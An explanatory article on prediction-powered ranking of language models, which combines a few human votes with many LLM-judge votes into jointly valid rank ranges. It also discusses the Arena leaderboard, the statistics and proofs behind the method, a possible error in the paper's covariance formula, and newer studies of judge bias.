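# Prediction-powered ranking of language models: rank-sets from a few human votes and many LLM judgments

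## Ranking models by votes, and why a single rank can mislead

Prediction-powered ranking is a statistical method for ranking large language models (LLMs) by how often people prefer their answers. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri et al., 2024) introduced it. The method combines a small set of human votes with a large set of votes from another language model, and gives each ranked model a range of possible ranks. The user chooses in advance how likely it should be that all the ranges contain the models' true ranks, which are the ranks that unlimited human votes would produce.

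Votes are useful because much of what people ask of a chatbot has no answer key. A multiple-choice exam can test how well a model does algebra but hardly how well it writes cover letters, and the model may have seen a published exam's questions during training. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described a free website that avoids both problems by letting visitors ask their own questions. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, calling it a tie or rejecting both as bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

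Each such choice is a pairwise comparison. Chiang and colleagues preferred this method to marks out of ten because a large crowd of strangers will not share one grading scale. The site began collecting votes in April 2023 and had about 240,000 by January 2024. It is now called Arena, and on 22 November 2026 its general text leaderboard was based on 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

### From votes to scores

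There are several ways to turn a pile of votes into an order. The Elo system, which comes from chess, adjusts two competitors' ratings after each contest. Newer votes therefore weigh more than older ones, and the same votes in a different sequence can give a different ranking. Arena started with Elo and then moved to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength score and treats all votes alike regardless of order. If model A has score a and model B has score b, the model sets

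P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

and a computer finds the scores that fit the votes best. Arena still works this way. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site added terms to its Bradley–Terry fit in May to cancel two biases in a new batch of votes, one of them a lean towards the answer on the left.

Giving each model a single score assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they also usually prefer A to C. In reality, people may usually prefer C to A. Chiang and colleagues replied that even where the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong, the fitted scores still have a usable margin of error, provided the analyst computes it in a way that allows for the misfit. The scores then measure the closest Bradley–Terry description of people's preferences, which may not be what a reader of the leaderboard had in mind.

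Chatzi and colleagues used the win rate instead. A model's win rate is the probability that people prefer its answer to that of an opponent drawn at random, with equal chances, from the other models. With k models in the field,

win rate of m = (1 / (k − 1)) × the sum, over every other model j, of P(people prefer m to j)

where each probability averages equally over the two display orders, so that a lean to the left or right cancels out. The order of the votes makes no difference, and circular preferences do no harm.

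A tie counts as a win for neither model, which can affect the ranking. Suppose that, against the same opponents, one model wins 40% of its comparisons, ties 40% and loses 20%, while another wins 45% and loses 55%. The second has the higher win rate, but the first would rank higher if each tie counted as half a win.

A model's win rate also depends on which other models it is compared with. The poster for Chatzi and colleagues' paper includes a table of results among five models. One model beats another 51 to 49 head to head, yet its win rate is about 25% against the other's 32%, because it does so badly against the strongest model. Without the strongest model, both have a win rate of 32%.

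The practical drawback of a win rate is that it needs votes on every pair of models, and k models make k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The 427 models on Arena's text board make 90,951 pairs. Unlike a plain win rate, the Bradley–Terry model can use votes against common opponents to place two models that were never compared directly.

### Ranges of ranks

A limited number of votes gives only a rough estimate of any score, and when models have similar scores, a small error can move one of them many places. A rank-set shows this uncertainty by giving the range of ranking positions that are consistent with the data for a model. With k models, the range starts as 1 to k. Each rival with a clearly higher score raises the lower end by one, and each rival with a clearly lower score reduces the upper end by one. Rivals whose scores are not clearly different leave the range unchanged.

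The poster shows an example result, again with five models, whose rank-sets are 1–2, 1–2, 3–4, 3–5 and 4–5. The votes place the first two models above the other three but don't show which of the two is better. Of the other three, the model with 3–4 is clearly ahead of the one with 4–5, but the votes don't show how the model with 3–5 compares with either.

How sure should anyone be of such ranges? Chatzi and colleagues ask for coverage of all the rank-sets at once:

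P(every model's true rank lies in its rank-set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the risk of error that the user accepts, for instance 0.05. This is much stricter than being 95% sure of each model separately. With twelve models and independent errors, twelve separate 95% ranges would all be right only about 54% of the time. A reader who scans a whole leaderboard for the best model relies on all the ranges together, so the joint probability is the relevant one.

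The ranges can be very wide. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026. The first-placed model had a rank set running from 1 to 29, and the sets for the top five models held 27 positions on average. First place was therefore no statistical ground for preferring that model to a couple of dozen others.

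A shortage of votes probably explains much of this. The mathematics board that Arena (2026) showed on 22 November had 726,401 votes about 410 models, or roughly 3,500 appearances per model, and only 33 points separated first place from fifteenth. The general text board had about 43,000 appearances per model, and Arena gave its leading model a range of just 1 to 3.

Arena calls its ranges "rank spreads", and they differ slightly from the rank-sets of the 2024 paper. Arena takes each model's own confidence interval and counts the rivals whose intervals lie entirely above or below it. This test is cautious for any one pair, because two intervals can overlap even when the votes separate the two models. But Arena doesn't give a probability that all the spreads are correct at once. Chiang and colleagues had proposed a guarantee closer to joint coverage in 2024, though it covered one direction at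 a time. With probability at least 1 − α, no model would receive a worse rank than its true one.

### Votes from a judge

More votes would narrow the ranges, but collecting them from people is slow and expensive, and new models keep arriving. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge instead, a language model that reads the prompt and both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) thought that such automatic labelling could save months or years of work and potentially millions of dollars. Since October 2026, Arena has also used an LLM judge to help score its separate leaderboard for AI agents. The judge decides whether a command that an agent ran really failed.

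Using an LLM as a judge assumes that it votes as people would. If it picks long answers more often than people do, wordy models rise in the ranking, and collecting more of its votes does not correct this. Ten thousand votes shrink the random error in a win rate to about one percentage point either way but leave the bias unchanged. This produces a narrow range around the wrong rank, which is arguably worse than a wide range because it looks reliable. Chatzi and colleagues found mismatches of this kind when they compared judges with Arena's voters.

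Their remedy is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. PPI estimates a quantity from many machine predictions, then subtracts the predictions' average error, measured on a small sample with human labels. Suppose an LLM judge votes on 10,000 of a model's comparisons, and the model wins 60% of them. On another 500 comparisons, where both the judge and people vote, the model wins 58% of the judge's votes and 50% of the human votes. The judge overrates the model by 8 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 8 = 52%.

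The 52% estimate can also be written as 50 + (60 − 58), which shows why it is higher than the 50% from human votes. The judge gave the model a win rate of 58% on the 500 shared comparisons and 60% on the 10,000 others. This suggests that the shared comparisons happened to be a little hard for the model and that the human figure is a little low. The calculation assumes that both batches come from the same mix of prompts and opponents. The judge can be biased, because the correction removes its average error, whatever that error is.

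A poor judge can still make the corrected estimate less precise than one based on the human votes alone. By the usual formulas, the 500 human votes alone give a margin of error of about 4.4 points at 95% confidence. If the judge and the people disagree in one out of ten shared comparisons about whether the model won, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 2.8 points. If they disagree in three out of ten, the margin is about 4.8 points, and the analyst would have done better to ignore the judge.

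PPI deals with this by using a judge weight, λ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much the judge's votes count. In the example, the estimate becomes 50 + λ × (60 − 58), which is 52% at λ = 1 and 50%, the estimate from human votes alone, at λ = 0. Boyeau and colleagues explain that, with large samples, the best choice of λ makes the estimate at least as precise as one from human votes alone.

### Two lines of earlier work

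Before Chatzi and colleagues, Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues used PPI to rank AI systems with *ARES* (2023), a tool for evaluating systems that look up documents before they answer. It trains small language models as judges, needs only a few human annotations and uses PPI for its confidence intervals. Boyeau and colleagues posted their paper at about the same time as Chatzi and colleagues' 2024 paper, and each team acknowledged the other. Boyeau's team applied PPI to Bradley–Terry scores, among other measures. In a test on five image classifiers, their estimates were as precise as ordinary estimates made with about 50% more labelled examples.

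Both projects produced single rankings. Chatzi and colleagues objected that the *ARES* rankings were not guaranteed to cover the true one, and that the confidence intervals in Boyeau and colleagues' work overlapped so much that rank-sets built from them would have been largely uninformative. The second objection is somewhat harsh, since Boyeau and colleagues acknowledged the overlap by treating models with overlapping intervals as tied in their ranking experiments.

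Statisticians had worried about league tables for decades, including tables of fertility clinics that patients might use to choose a clinic. Most gave each clinic or school its own interval of ranks. A few recent papers built rank-sets that hold for all institutions at once, including one by Diaa Al Mohamad, Jelle Goeman and Erik van Zwet. These methods had no way to use machine predictions. They also estimated each institution's score from its own independent sample, then widened the ranges to allow for the many comparisons.

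Each vote compares two models, so the models' win rates do not come from independent samples. Chatzi and colleagues therefore used PPI to estimate all the win rates jointly, along with the covariance of their errors, and derived the rank-sets from those estimates.

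## How the rank-sets are built, and what the proof guarantees

The calculation starts from two batches of comparisons. People and the LLM judge have both voted on n of them, and the judge alone has voted on another N, usually a much larger number. Every model has to appear in both batches. Chatzi and colleagues then estimate the win rate of a model m as

estimate = λ × (judge's figure, large batch) − [λ × (judge's figure, shared batch) − (people's figure, shared batch)]

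where each figure is the share of m's comparisons in that batch that m won. The square brackets hold the judge's measured error. The judge weight λ can stay at 1 for now.

The numbers below are invented, for three models and no ties.

| Model | Judge, large batch | Judge, shared batch | People, shared batch | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
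| C | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The judge alone would put B first, but on the shared comparisons it gave A 13 points too few and B 13 too many. Correcting for this puts A first.

Each model gets its own correction. In the example, the judge's average error over the three models is zero, so a single correction for all of them would have left B in first place. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one model, because the assumptions behind a correction may hold better for some models than for others. But separate corrections each rely on fewer votes. If 990 shared comparisons are spread evenly over 12 models, each model's correction rests on 165 of them.

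### From estimates to ranges

The next step is to work out how far off the estimates could be, using a covariance matrix, a table that gives the variance of each model's estimate and shows how the errors of different models are related. The errors are correlated because every vote that A wins against B is a vote that B loses. Suppose that in the example the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 0.07 for the difference between any two models. An analyst who treated the three estimates as independent would underestimate it at about 0.057.

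With enough votes, the errors follow a bell curve in k dimensions, one for each model. A point in this space is a list of k candidate win rates, and the plausible lists form an ellipsoid around the estimates. This confidence ellipsoid contains every list x for which

(x − θ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x − θ̂) ≤ χ²

where θ̂ is the list of estimates and Σ̂ is the estimated covariance matrix. The cutoff χ² comes from the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, which describes the sum of k squared standard normal variables. It is the value that such a sum stays below with probability 1 − α. For three models and α = 0.05 it is 7.815.

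For any two models there is a flat surface in this space on which their win rates are equal. If the ellipsoid lies entirely on one side of the surface, every plausible list of win rates has the same model ahead. Chatzi and colleagues calculate the distance between the two:

distance = (gap between the two estimates − √χ² × standard error of the gap) / √2

Only the sign of the distance matters, so the method separates two models if the gap between their estimates is more than √χ² standard errors.

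In the example, the gap has to exceed 0.07 × √7.815, or about 0.196. Only A's lead over C, at 0.25, is large enough. A leads B by 0.14, and B leads C by 0.11. The rank-sets come from counting the models placed above and below each one. A has one model below it, which rules out last place, so its rank-set is 1–2. C has one above it, which rules out first place, so its rank-set is 2–3. B has none placed above or below it, so its rank-set is 1–3.

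An ordinary 95% test of A against B alone would have separated them, since it needs a gap of only 0.137. The threshold here is stricter because the rank-sets have to be right about all the models at once. A and B would need about twice as many human votes and LLM judgments to pass it.

Chatzi and colleagues released a program that computes the rank-sets from one file of human votes and one of judge votes. Its sample output for five models happens to show the same pattern as the example, with ranges of 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 at the top, followed by two models that both have the range 4–5. The program can run on an ordinary desktop computer.

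### The proof

Chatzi and colleagues prove that, as n grows without limit, the probability that every rank-set contains its model's true rank is at least 1 − α. Two models with exactly the same true win rate share a range of true ranks, and their rank-sets must each contain the whole range.

The proof shows that a rank-set can be wrong only if the true win rates lie outside the ellipsoid. Suppose the range for model m starts too low down the table, at 3 when the true rank is 2. The range starts at one plus the number of rivals that the method counted as certainly better than m. Since that count is too high, at least one of those rivals is not in fact better. But the method counts a rival as certainly better only if it beats m at every point of the ellipsoid. This rival does not beat m at the true win rates, so they must lie outside the ellipsoid. The same argument works for a range that ends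 too high up the table.

A rank-set can be wrong only if the ellipsoid does not contain the true values, and the probability of that approaches α as the number of votes grows. The proof assumes nothing about the judge's quality, so this guarantee holds even with a bad judge.

The rank-sets can all be right even if the ellipsoid misses the true values, for example when every estimate is a little too high by the same amount.

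### What a guarantee in the limit is worth

Taken literally, the theorem is weak, because a plain ranking with no ranges would also satisfy it unless two models are exactly tied. If the true win rates all differ and stay fixed as the number of votes grows, the probability that sorting the estimates gives the right ranking approaches 1. But users need to know how well the method works with a few hundred or a few thousand votes and several nearly equal models.

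The proof is more helpful here than the theorem because it shows that only the ellipsoid depends on a large sample. The step from the ellipsoid to the rank-sets holds for any number of votes and for any gaps between models, however small. This is an advantage because the central limit theorem, the usual reason for expecting bell-shaped errors, does not apply to estimated ranks, as Chandra and Xie (2025) explain in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*. Chatzi and colleagues apply the theorem to win rates instead, where it is valid.

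As a rule of thumb, the approximation needs about 100 human-labelled examples for a single average, according to the documentation of glide-py, a software library for prediction-powered inference. A ranking needs more because the approximation has to work for every model. Comparing each pair of 12 models once gives 66 comparisons, but only 11 involving each model. The theorem also assumes that all votes are honest and come independently from fixed distributions, and the quality of the estimates depends on the mix of opponents each model faces.

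Chatzi and colleagues leave a finite-sample guarantee to future work. Chandra and Xie offer one for rankings in general. Their method repeatedly simulates the noise that could have produced the data and keeps every ranking that is consistent with the data under some plausible draw of the noise. If the noise model is right, the kept rankings include the true one with probability at least 1 − α at any sample size. In 1,000 simulated runs with 16 populations and 100 observations from each, their 95% sets contained the whole true ranking 97.6% of the time, but the rank ranges were wide, averaging more than nine places.

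They also ranked ten jokes by applying the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among more than two options, to people's favourites from groups of three. With 1,200 choices, most of their ranges were narrower than those from a standard large-sample method, with one joke's range being 2–6 instead of 2–9. With 9,600 choices, the two methods gave similar results.

Chandra and Xie's method would be hard to apply to human and LLM votes because it requires knowing the distribution of the noise. The Plackett–Luce model provides one, but only by assuming that each language model has a single strength score, which win rates avoid. Plackett–Luce also doesn't describe how an LLM judge's errors relate to people's votes.

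### The ellipsoid is cautious

The large-sample approximation is less worrying because the method is stricter than a ranking requires. The ellipsoid protects against errors in every possible combination of win rates, but a ranking uses only the differences between pairs. For 12 models and α = 0.05, the method separates two models only if they are at least 4.59 standard errors apart. Tukey's method, which is designed for comparing all pairs, requires about 3.3 when the estimates are equally precise. Even the Bonferroni correction, a conservative method that divides α by the number of pairs (66), requires only about 3.4. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet built their rank-sets on Tukey's method.

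Unlike earlier work on joint rank-sets, Chatzi and colleagues' method needs no correction for multiple comparisons, which they present as an advantage. But the ellipsoid needs about twice as many votes to separate the same two models as the correction would, because its cutoff is 4.59 instead of 3.3 and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes.

If the errors are bell-shaped and the covariance is right, the probability that the method wrongly separates any of the 66 pairs is at most 0.03%, far below the 5% that the user accepted. This leaves a wide margin for an imperfect approximation.

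For human votes alone, a guarantee for finite samples would require only a slightly larger gap between models than the ellipsoid does, because the ellipsoid is so conservative. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value, whatever the sample size. With 165 votes for each of 12 models, it puts all the win rates within 0.137 of their estimates with 95% probability, so a gap of 0.274 is enough to separate two models. For models that win about half their comparisons, the ellipsoid needs a gap of about 0.264. This method doesn't extend well to the judge's votes. The correction term can take a wider range of values than a single vote, and Hoeffding's intervals widen with that range, so they would grow even with a good judge.

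### The printed covariance formula

All of this presumes a correct covariance matrix, and the formula in the paper appears to contain an error. A win rate is an average over one model's own comparisons, so its variance is the sum of the squared deviations in those comparisons divided by the square of their number. Both the published paper and the preprint instead divide by n² and N², the squares of the total numbers of comparisons among all models. The algorithm for human votes alone has the same divisor.

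In a balanced design, each of the n shared comparisons involves two of the k models, so each model takes part in 2n/k of them. The printed variance is therefore too small by a factor of

(2n/k)² / n² = (2/k)²

and the same holds for the N other comparisons. For 12 models the variance comes out 36 times too small and the standard error six times too small. In the three-model example, 0.07 would become 0.047 and the required gap would fall to 0.130, which would give A sole possession of first place.

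Anyone who programs the method from the paper should correct this error. With 12 models, the uncorrected formula would separate two models once their estimates differ by 0.76 true standard errors, instead of 4.59, and would declare two equally good models different about 44% of the time. In a balanced design, the error does not affect the judge weight, because it cancels out in the ratio that the weight depends on.

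The error may be only in the printed formula, so it is not evidence that the paper's experiments went wrong. The guide to the released code places these calculations in a file called estimate.py, which may divide by the right counts. The code must differ from the article in at least one place, because the printed algorithm for the judge weight inverts a matrix with k rows and n columns, which has no inverse unless k and n are equal.

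### How much the judge can save

For a single win rate, the best value of the judge weight λ depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's votes and people's votes on the same comparisons. With that value,

variance = (variance from human votes alone) × (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

Suppose ρ is 0.5, 990 comparisons have both a human vote and a judge vote, and 5,346 have only a judge vote. The variance is then 79% of what it would be with the human votes alone. Getting the same reduction from human votes would take about 27% more of them, or about 1,255 in total. Even unlimited judge votes would be equivalent to only 33% more human votes, because the judge's error still has to be measured on the 990 comparisons that have both.

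Chatzi and colleagues use one λ for all the models and choose it to minimise the sum of the variances of their estimated win rates. This is a compromise, because no single weight suits every model if the judge matches people's preferences better on some models' answers than on others'. The rank-sets also depend on the variance of the differences between models' estimated win rates, which this choice of λ doesn't minimise directly.

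Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for yes-or-no scores on randomly chosen examples, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can have a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best λ. This result covers win rates against random opponents. The judge can therefore multiply the effective number of human votes by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²).

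Dorner and colleagues' best-known result is that this factor is at most two if the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. For win rates, this means that the judge's rate of agreement with people about whether the model won is no higher than the model's win rate. That is realistic for a new model that beats nearly everything, but not for a typical model on a leaderboard, which wins half its comparisons or fewer, while a useful judge agrees with people well over half the time. For such models they give a looser limit, which is four if the judge is wrong half as often as the model loses.

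In practice the gains are smaller. If people and the judge both have a model winning half its comparisons, they must agree on about 85% of them for the judge to double the effective number of human votes. At 75% agreement, the effective number rises by a third. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible factor for six chatbots on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert votes as the truth. The factor was below two for every model, though close to two for some. They also reviewed earlier applications, including Chatzi and colleagues' own, and found that the gain was rarely above 50% and never reached 100%.

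Newer results are similar. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined 30 human annotations of search results with judgments by Claude 3 Sonnet. This reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as 60% more annotations would.

A high agreement rate can be misleading. If a model wins 90% of its comparisons and a judge randomly votes for it 90% of the time, the judge agrees with people in 82% of cases and has no bias. Yet its votes contain no information about which comparisons the model lost, so the correlation and the saving are both zero. Dorner and colleagues proved that this can happen at any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

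Asking a judge for a probability instead of a verdict can make its judgments more useful. Dorner and colleagues tried this on a multiple-choice test, with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge. It consistently increased the savings in ground-truth labels, but they stayed below a factor of two for models about as good as the judge or better. Chatzi and colleagues' judges answered only A, B or tie.

Lowering the cutoff may help more than using the judge. With 12 models, replacing the ellipsoid's cutoff of 4.59 standard errors with Tukey's 3.3 helps about as much as doubling the votes, which is more than the judge contributed in any application Dorner and colleagues reviewed. An analyst could do both, since the corrected win rates and their covariance work equally well with a test designed for pairs.

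## The test on Chatbot Arena votes

Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on an early release of Chatbot Arena data, in which 13,383 people had cast 33,481 votes on 20 models. They removed toxic prompts and multi-turn conversations, then had three LLMs (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) judge the rest. Each judge was told to consider relevance, helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and level of detail, and to reply only with A, B, or C for a tie. The researchers discarded any comparison in which a judge wrote more than a letter. They kept 12 models, chosen so that every pair had at least 96 comparisons. This left 14,947 comparisons, each with one human vote and one vote from each judge.

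The 12 ranked models were chatbots from 2023, such as GPT-4, Claude 1, PaLM 2 and the open models Vicuna and Alpaca. Two of the judges were newer versions of ranked models, and the third came from the company that made two of the other ranked models. Any bias towards related models would therefore appear in the judges' rankings.

Chatzi and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Each time they drew 6,336 comparisons at random, 96 for each of the 66 pairs of models, and built rank-sets in four ways:

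- **Baseline:** all 6,336 human votes.
- **Judge only:** one judge's votes on the same 6,336 comparisons.
- **Few human votes only:** in the main setting, 990 human votes, or 15 per pair.
- **Combination:** those 990 human votes and the judge's votes on all 6,336 comparisons.

The test could not measure coverage, because nobody knows the true win rates of these models, so it used the baseline's rank-sets in place of the true ranks. The main measure was the share of repetitions in which, for all 12 models, a method's rank-set had at least one position in common with the baseline's. A method could always meet this condition by giving every model the range 1–12, so the paper plots this share against the average width of the ranges, for ten values of α between 0.01 and 0.4.

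### Results

Rank-sets from an LLM judge alone overlapped the baseline's far less often than those from 990 human votes, sometimes by orders of magnitude. GPT-4's rank-sets were narrow but often covered the wrong positions. With GPT-4 as the judge and α = 0.05, the position that appeared most often in a model's rank-sets differed from the baseline's for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. When GPT-4's judgments were combined with the human votes, it differed for 3.

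Combining a few human votes with judgments from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus gave rank-sets that overlapped the baseline more often than rank-sets of similar width from the human votes alone. GPT-4 helped most, and GPT-3.5 gave no clear gain. This pattern is roughly what the judge weight λ is meant to produce.

The 990 human votes probably account for most of the drop from 7 mismatched models to 3, which makes the drop weaker evidence for combining them with LLM judgments. All three judges had 7 mismatches when used alone, and all three combinations had 3, even the one with GPT-3.5, a judge that hardly helped. Chatzi and colleagues also found that few human votes alone and the three combinations did not differ significantly in how uncertain the positions were.

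They also varied the number of human votes, from 66 (one per pair) to 2,970 (45 per pair). The trade-off between width and overlap improved quickly over the first few hundred votes and more slowly after that.

### How far to trust the overlap measure

Overlap is a lenient test because a method's rank-sets can overlap the baseline's for every model even when the two contradict each other. Suppose that, among three models, a method finds only that A is better than C, while the baseline finds only that C is better than A. The method's rank-sets are 1–2 for A, 1–3 for B and 2–3 for C, and the baseline's are 2–3 for A, 1–3 for B and 1–2 for C. Every model's two ranges overlap, but no single ranking fits both sets, because A and C would both have to be second. Chatzi and colleagues nevertheless describe the measure as showing how often some single ranking fits both sets.

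Chatzi and colleagues also tried a stricter measure, the share of repetitions in which a method's rank-sets entirely contained the baseline's. Every method scored very low, with the judges alone at or near zero. The few human votes did better, both alone and combined with a judge, but there was no clear difference between the two approaches. They acknowledge that this is why they used overlap for the main results. The stricter measure is also flawed, because it penalises a narrow, correct rank-set whenever the baseline's is wider. Still, the evidence that a judge adds something to 990 human votes depends on the choice of measure.

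The very low scores are odd because ranges from 990 votes should be much wider than ranges from 6,336, and a wide range easily contains a narrow one. With a correctly scaled covariance matrix and α = 0.05, the usual formulas imply that the ranges from 990 human votes would contain all the baseline's ranges in more than nine repetitions out of ten. This suggests that the experiment's ranges were too narrow, which would happen if the code used the same wrong divisor as the printed covariance formula. The error would affect all four approaches, so comparing them is still informative. Correcting it would change the widths and overlap rates, and the judges alone would probably look less bad, because wider ranges overlap more often.

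The baseline also shares data with the methods it is used to evaluate. It includes the 990 human votes, about 16% of its total, and the judges vote on the same 6,336 comparisons. Any oddity in that sample of prompts affects both the baseline and the methods' results, so agreement with the baseline overstates agreement with the truth. The effect is small for the combination of human and judge votes. A judge whose votes have a correlation of 0.5 with people's would seem to reduce the variance by 25%, but the real reduction is 21%.

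All 1,000 repetitions draw on the same 14,947 comparisons. The error bars on the average widths are under 0.02 of a position in the main setting, but they measure variation from redrawing these comparisons, not how the results would change with new voters.

Chatzi and colleagues name further limits. They used only one platform and three judges. Arena's visitors choose the prompts they vote on, which may bias the results in several ways. Two of the method's assumptions may also fail, because someone with money at stake could vote strategically to raise a model's rank, and prompts and preferences may change over time.

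### Judges since 2024

The three judges are long out of date, so newer judges might not fail in the same ways. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested newer judges on 4,000 Arena comparisons from 2025 among nine models. Each judge saw every comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and Han and Kim counted a win only if the judge picked the same model both times. They measured agreement on single votes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

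| Judge | κ with human votes | Pairs of models ranked in the opposite order from people, out of 36 | Extra lean towards its own company's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | +19 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | −14 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | +13 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | +17 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | −4 points (not clearly different from zero) |

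The κ values are low partly because the votes are noisy. Each comparison has only one person's vote, and another person might well have disagreed. The rankings average out much of that noise, but they still differ greatly from judge to judge. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its poor result.

The larger models, Opus and Sonnet, matched the voters less well than the cheaper Haiku, and both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while people ranked it seventh. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, though they did not test this. Even if a model's judgments are better than the voters', its ranking is still not a ranking of human preferences.

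More votes from the same judge often did not help. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of models on which people had a clear favourite. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus failed to settle on the people's favourite in 8 pairs and Luna in 16. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to get 22 of the 23 right, fewer than people needed on several pairs. Some judges are now very good at picking the people's favourite, but human votes were needed to identify those judges.

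Asking several judges is not a reliable substitute. Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies, but each made only one mistake, and it was the same one. A majority vote of all five judges ranked the models less accurately than either of them. In a September 2026 study by Arena, which Han and Kim summarise, twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

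Arena also found that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) showed that the bias can extend to a judge's "student" models, which learn from its output. Some of the literature may exaggerate self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) identified a confound in the usual experiments and estimated that dealing with it could cut measurement error by 89.6%. The cause matters less for a ranking, because a judge that overrates a model misplaces it whether or not self-preference is the reason.

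LLM judges are also still sensitive to the order of the answers. On coding tasks, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports a gap of 8–24% between general-purpose judges' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on a measure that takes order into account. Randomizing the display order cancels this effect on average, but the sensitivity still adds noise to the votes.

### Good rankings from poor votes

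Other recent studies report much better results for LLM judges. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight judges each vote on about 25,000 comparisons among 55 Arena models. Agreement on single votes was as low as in Han and Kim's study, with κ between 0.15 and 0.23. Yet the rank correlation with the human leaderboard was between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with a median of 0.78 for Han and Kim's judges on a similar measure. *Decentralized Arena* (2026), a system in which language models judge one another, reached a correlation of up to 97% with human judgements across 66 models.

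The difference probably comes partly from which models are ranked. A high correlation is easier to get on a list of 55 or 66 models that runs from weak to strong than on nine popular ones. A ranking can also have a high correlation and still contain errors at the top, where readers look first. Kargi and Salinas give the example of Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by LLM judges. When the judge was changed, Gemini-2.5's win rate fell from 79% to 49% and its rank from second to eighth, although the stated margins of error were only 2 to 2.5 points.

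The judges in their study also exaggerated the gaps between models, typically placing strong ones too high and weak ones too low. Using how strongly the judge preferred an answer, rather than only a win, loss or tie, reduced the average error to 17.9 points on Arena's scale. That is still more than half the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's mathematics board.

The number of human votes that prediction-powered ranking saves depends on ρ, the vote-by-vote correlation between the judge and people. Han and Kim's figures imply a ρ of roughly 0.35 for Flash-Lite and 0.25 for Sonnet, so even unlimited votes from these judges would help only as much as about 14% and 7% more human votes, respectively. These are estimates, because Han and Kim planned to include a prediction-powered method in their study but did not implement it. If they are about right, a judge can rank models almost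 exactly as people do and still save very few human votes, because the method's correction assumes nothing about the judge.

Some newer methods avoid that drawback by making assumptions. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which scores new models with a reward model, a system that learned from millions of Arena votes to predict which answer people will prefer. According to Arena, it predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5, and its scores for models released after its training data ended had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the live results. It picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart. Comparing models with closer scores still requires human votes, often a great many.

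Prediction-powered ranking cannot handle a new model that has no human votes yet. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*. Their method learns a judge's biases from older models and corrects for them in the new one. This works only if the judge has the same biases on the new model's answers as it had on similar earlier answers, which is not always true. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a judge of short stories that had agreed strongly with people in an earlier setting. On pairs of stories from frontier models, it chose the reasoning model's story 98.3% of the time, while people chose it only 55.2% of the time.

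## Simulations with a known true ranking

Because researchers choose the true win rates in a simulation, they can measure coverage, which they could not do in the test on real votes. Chatzi and colleagues ran a simulation with eight models and a coverage target of 90%. They drew the models' true win rates at random, then created three judges by adding random errors of up to 5, 10 or 30 percentage points to these win rates and rescaling the results. Each of the 300 repetitions had 50,000 simulated comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs of models.

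Rank-sets built from a judge's comparisons alone often missed true ranks. They contained all eight in 38% of repetitions for the most accurate judge, and in 13% and 0% for the other two. Because each model had 12,500 comparisons, the ranges were too narrow to cover a bias of several points.

Coverage from combining a judge with human votes rose with the number of human votes and was higher for the more accurate judges. Chatzi and colleagues consider the rise consistent with their theorem, but both patterns also suggest that the ranges were too narrow. The ellipsoid is so cautious that, if the bell-curve approximation holds, the chance of even one wrong separation among the eight models is below 1%. Coverage should therefore start near 100% and have almost no room to rise. The printed covariance formula would make the ranges too narrow, since with eight models it makes the standard errors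 four times too small. A poor approximation at very small n may also have contributed.

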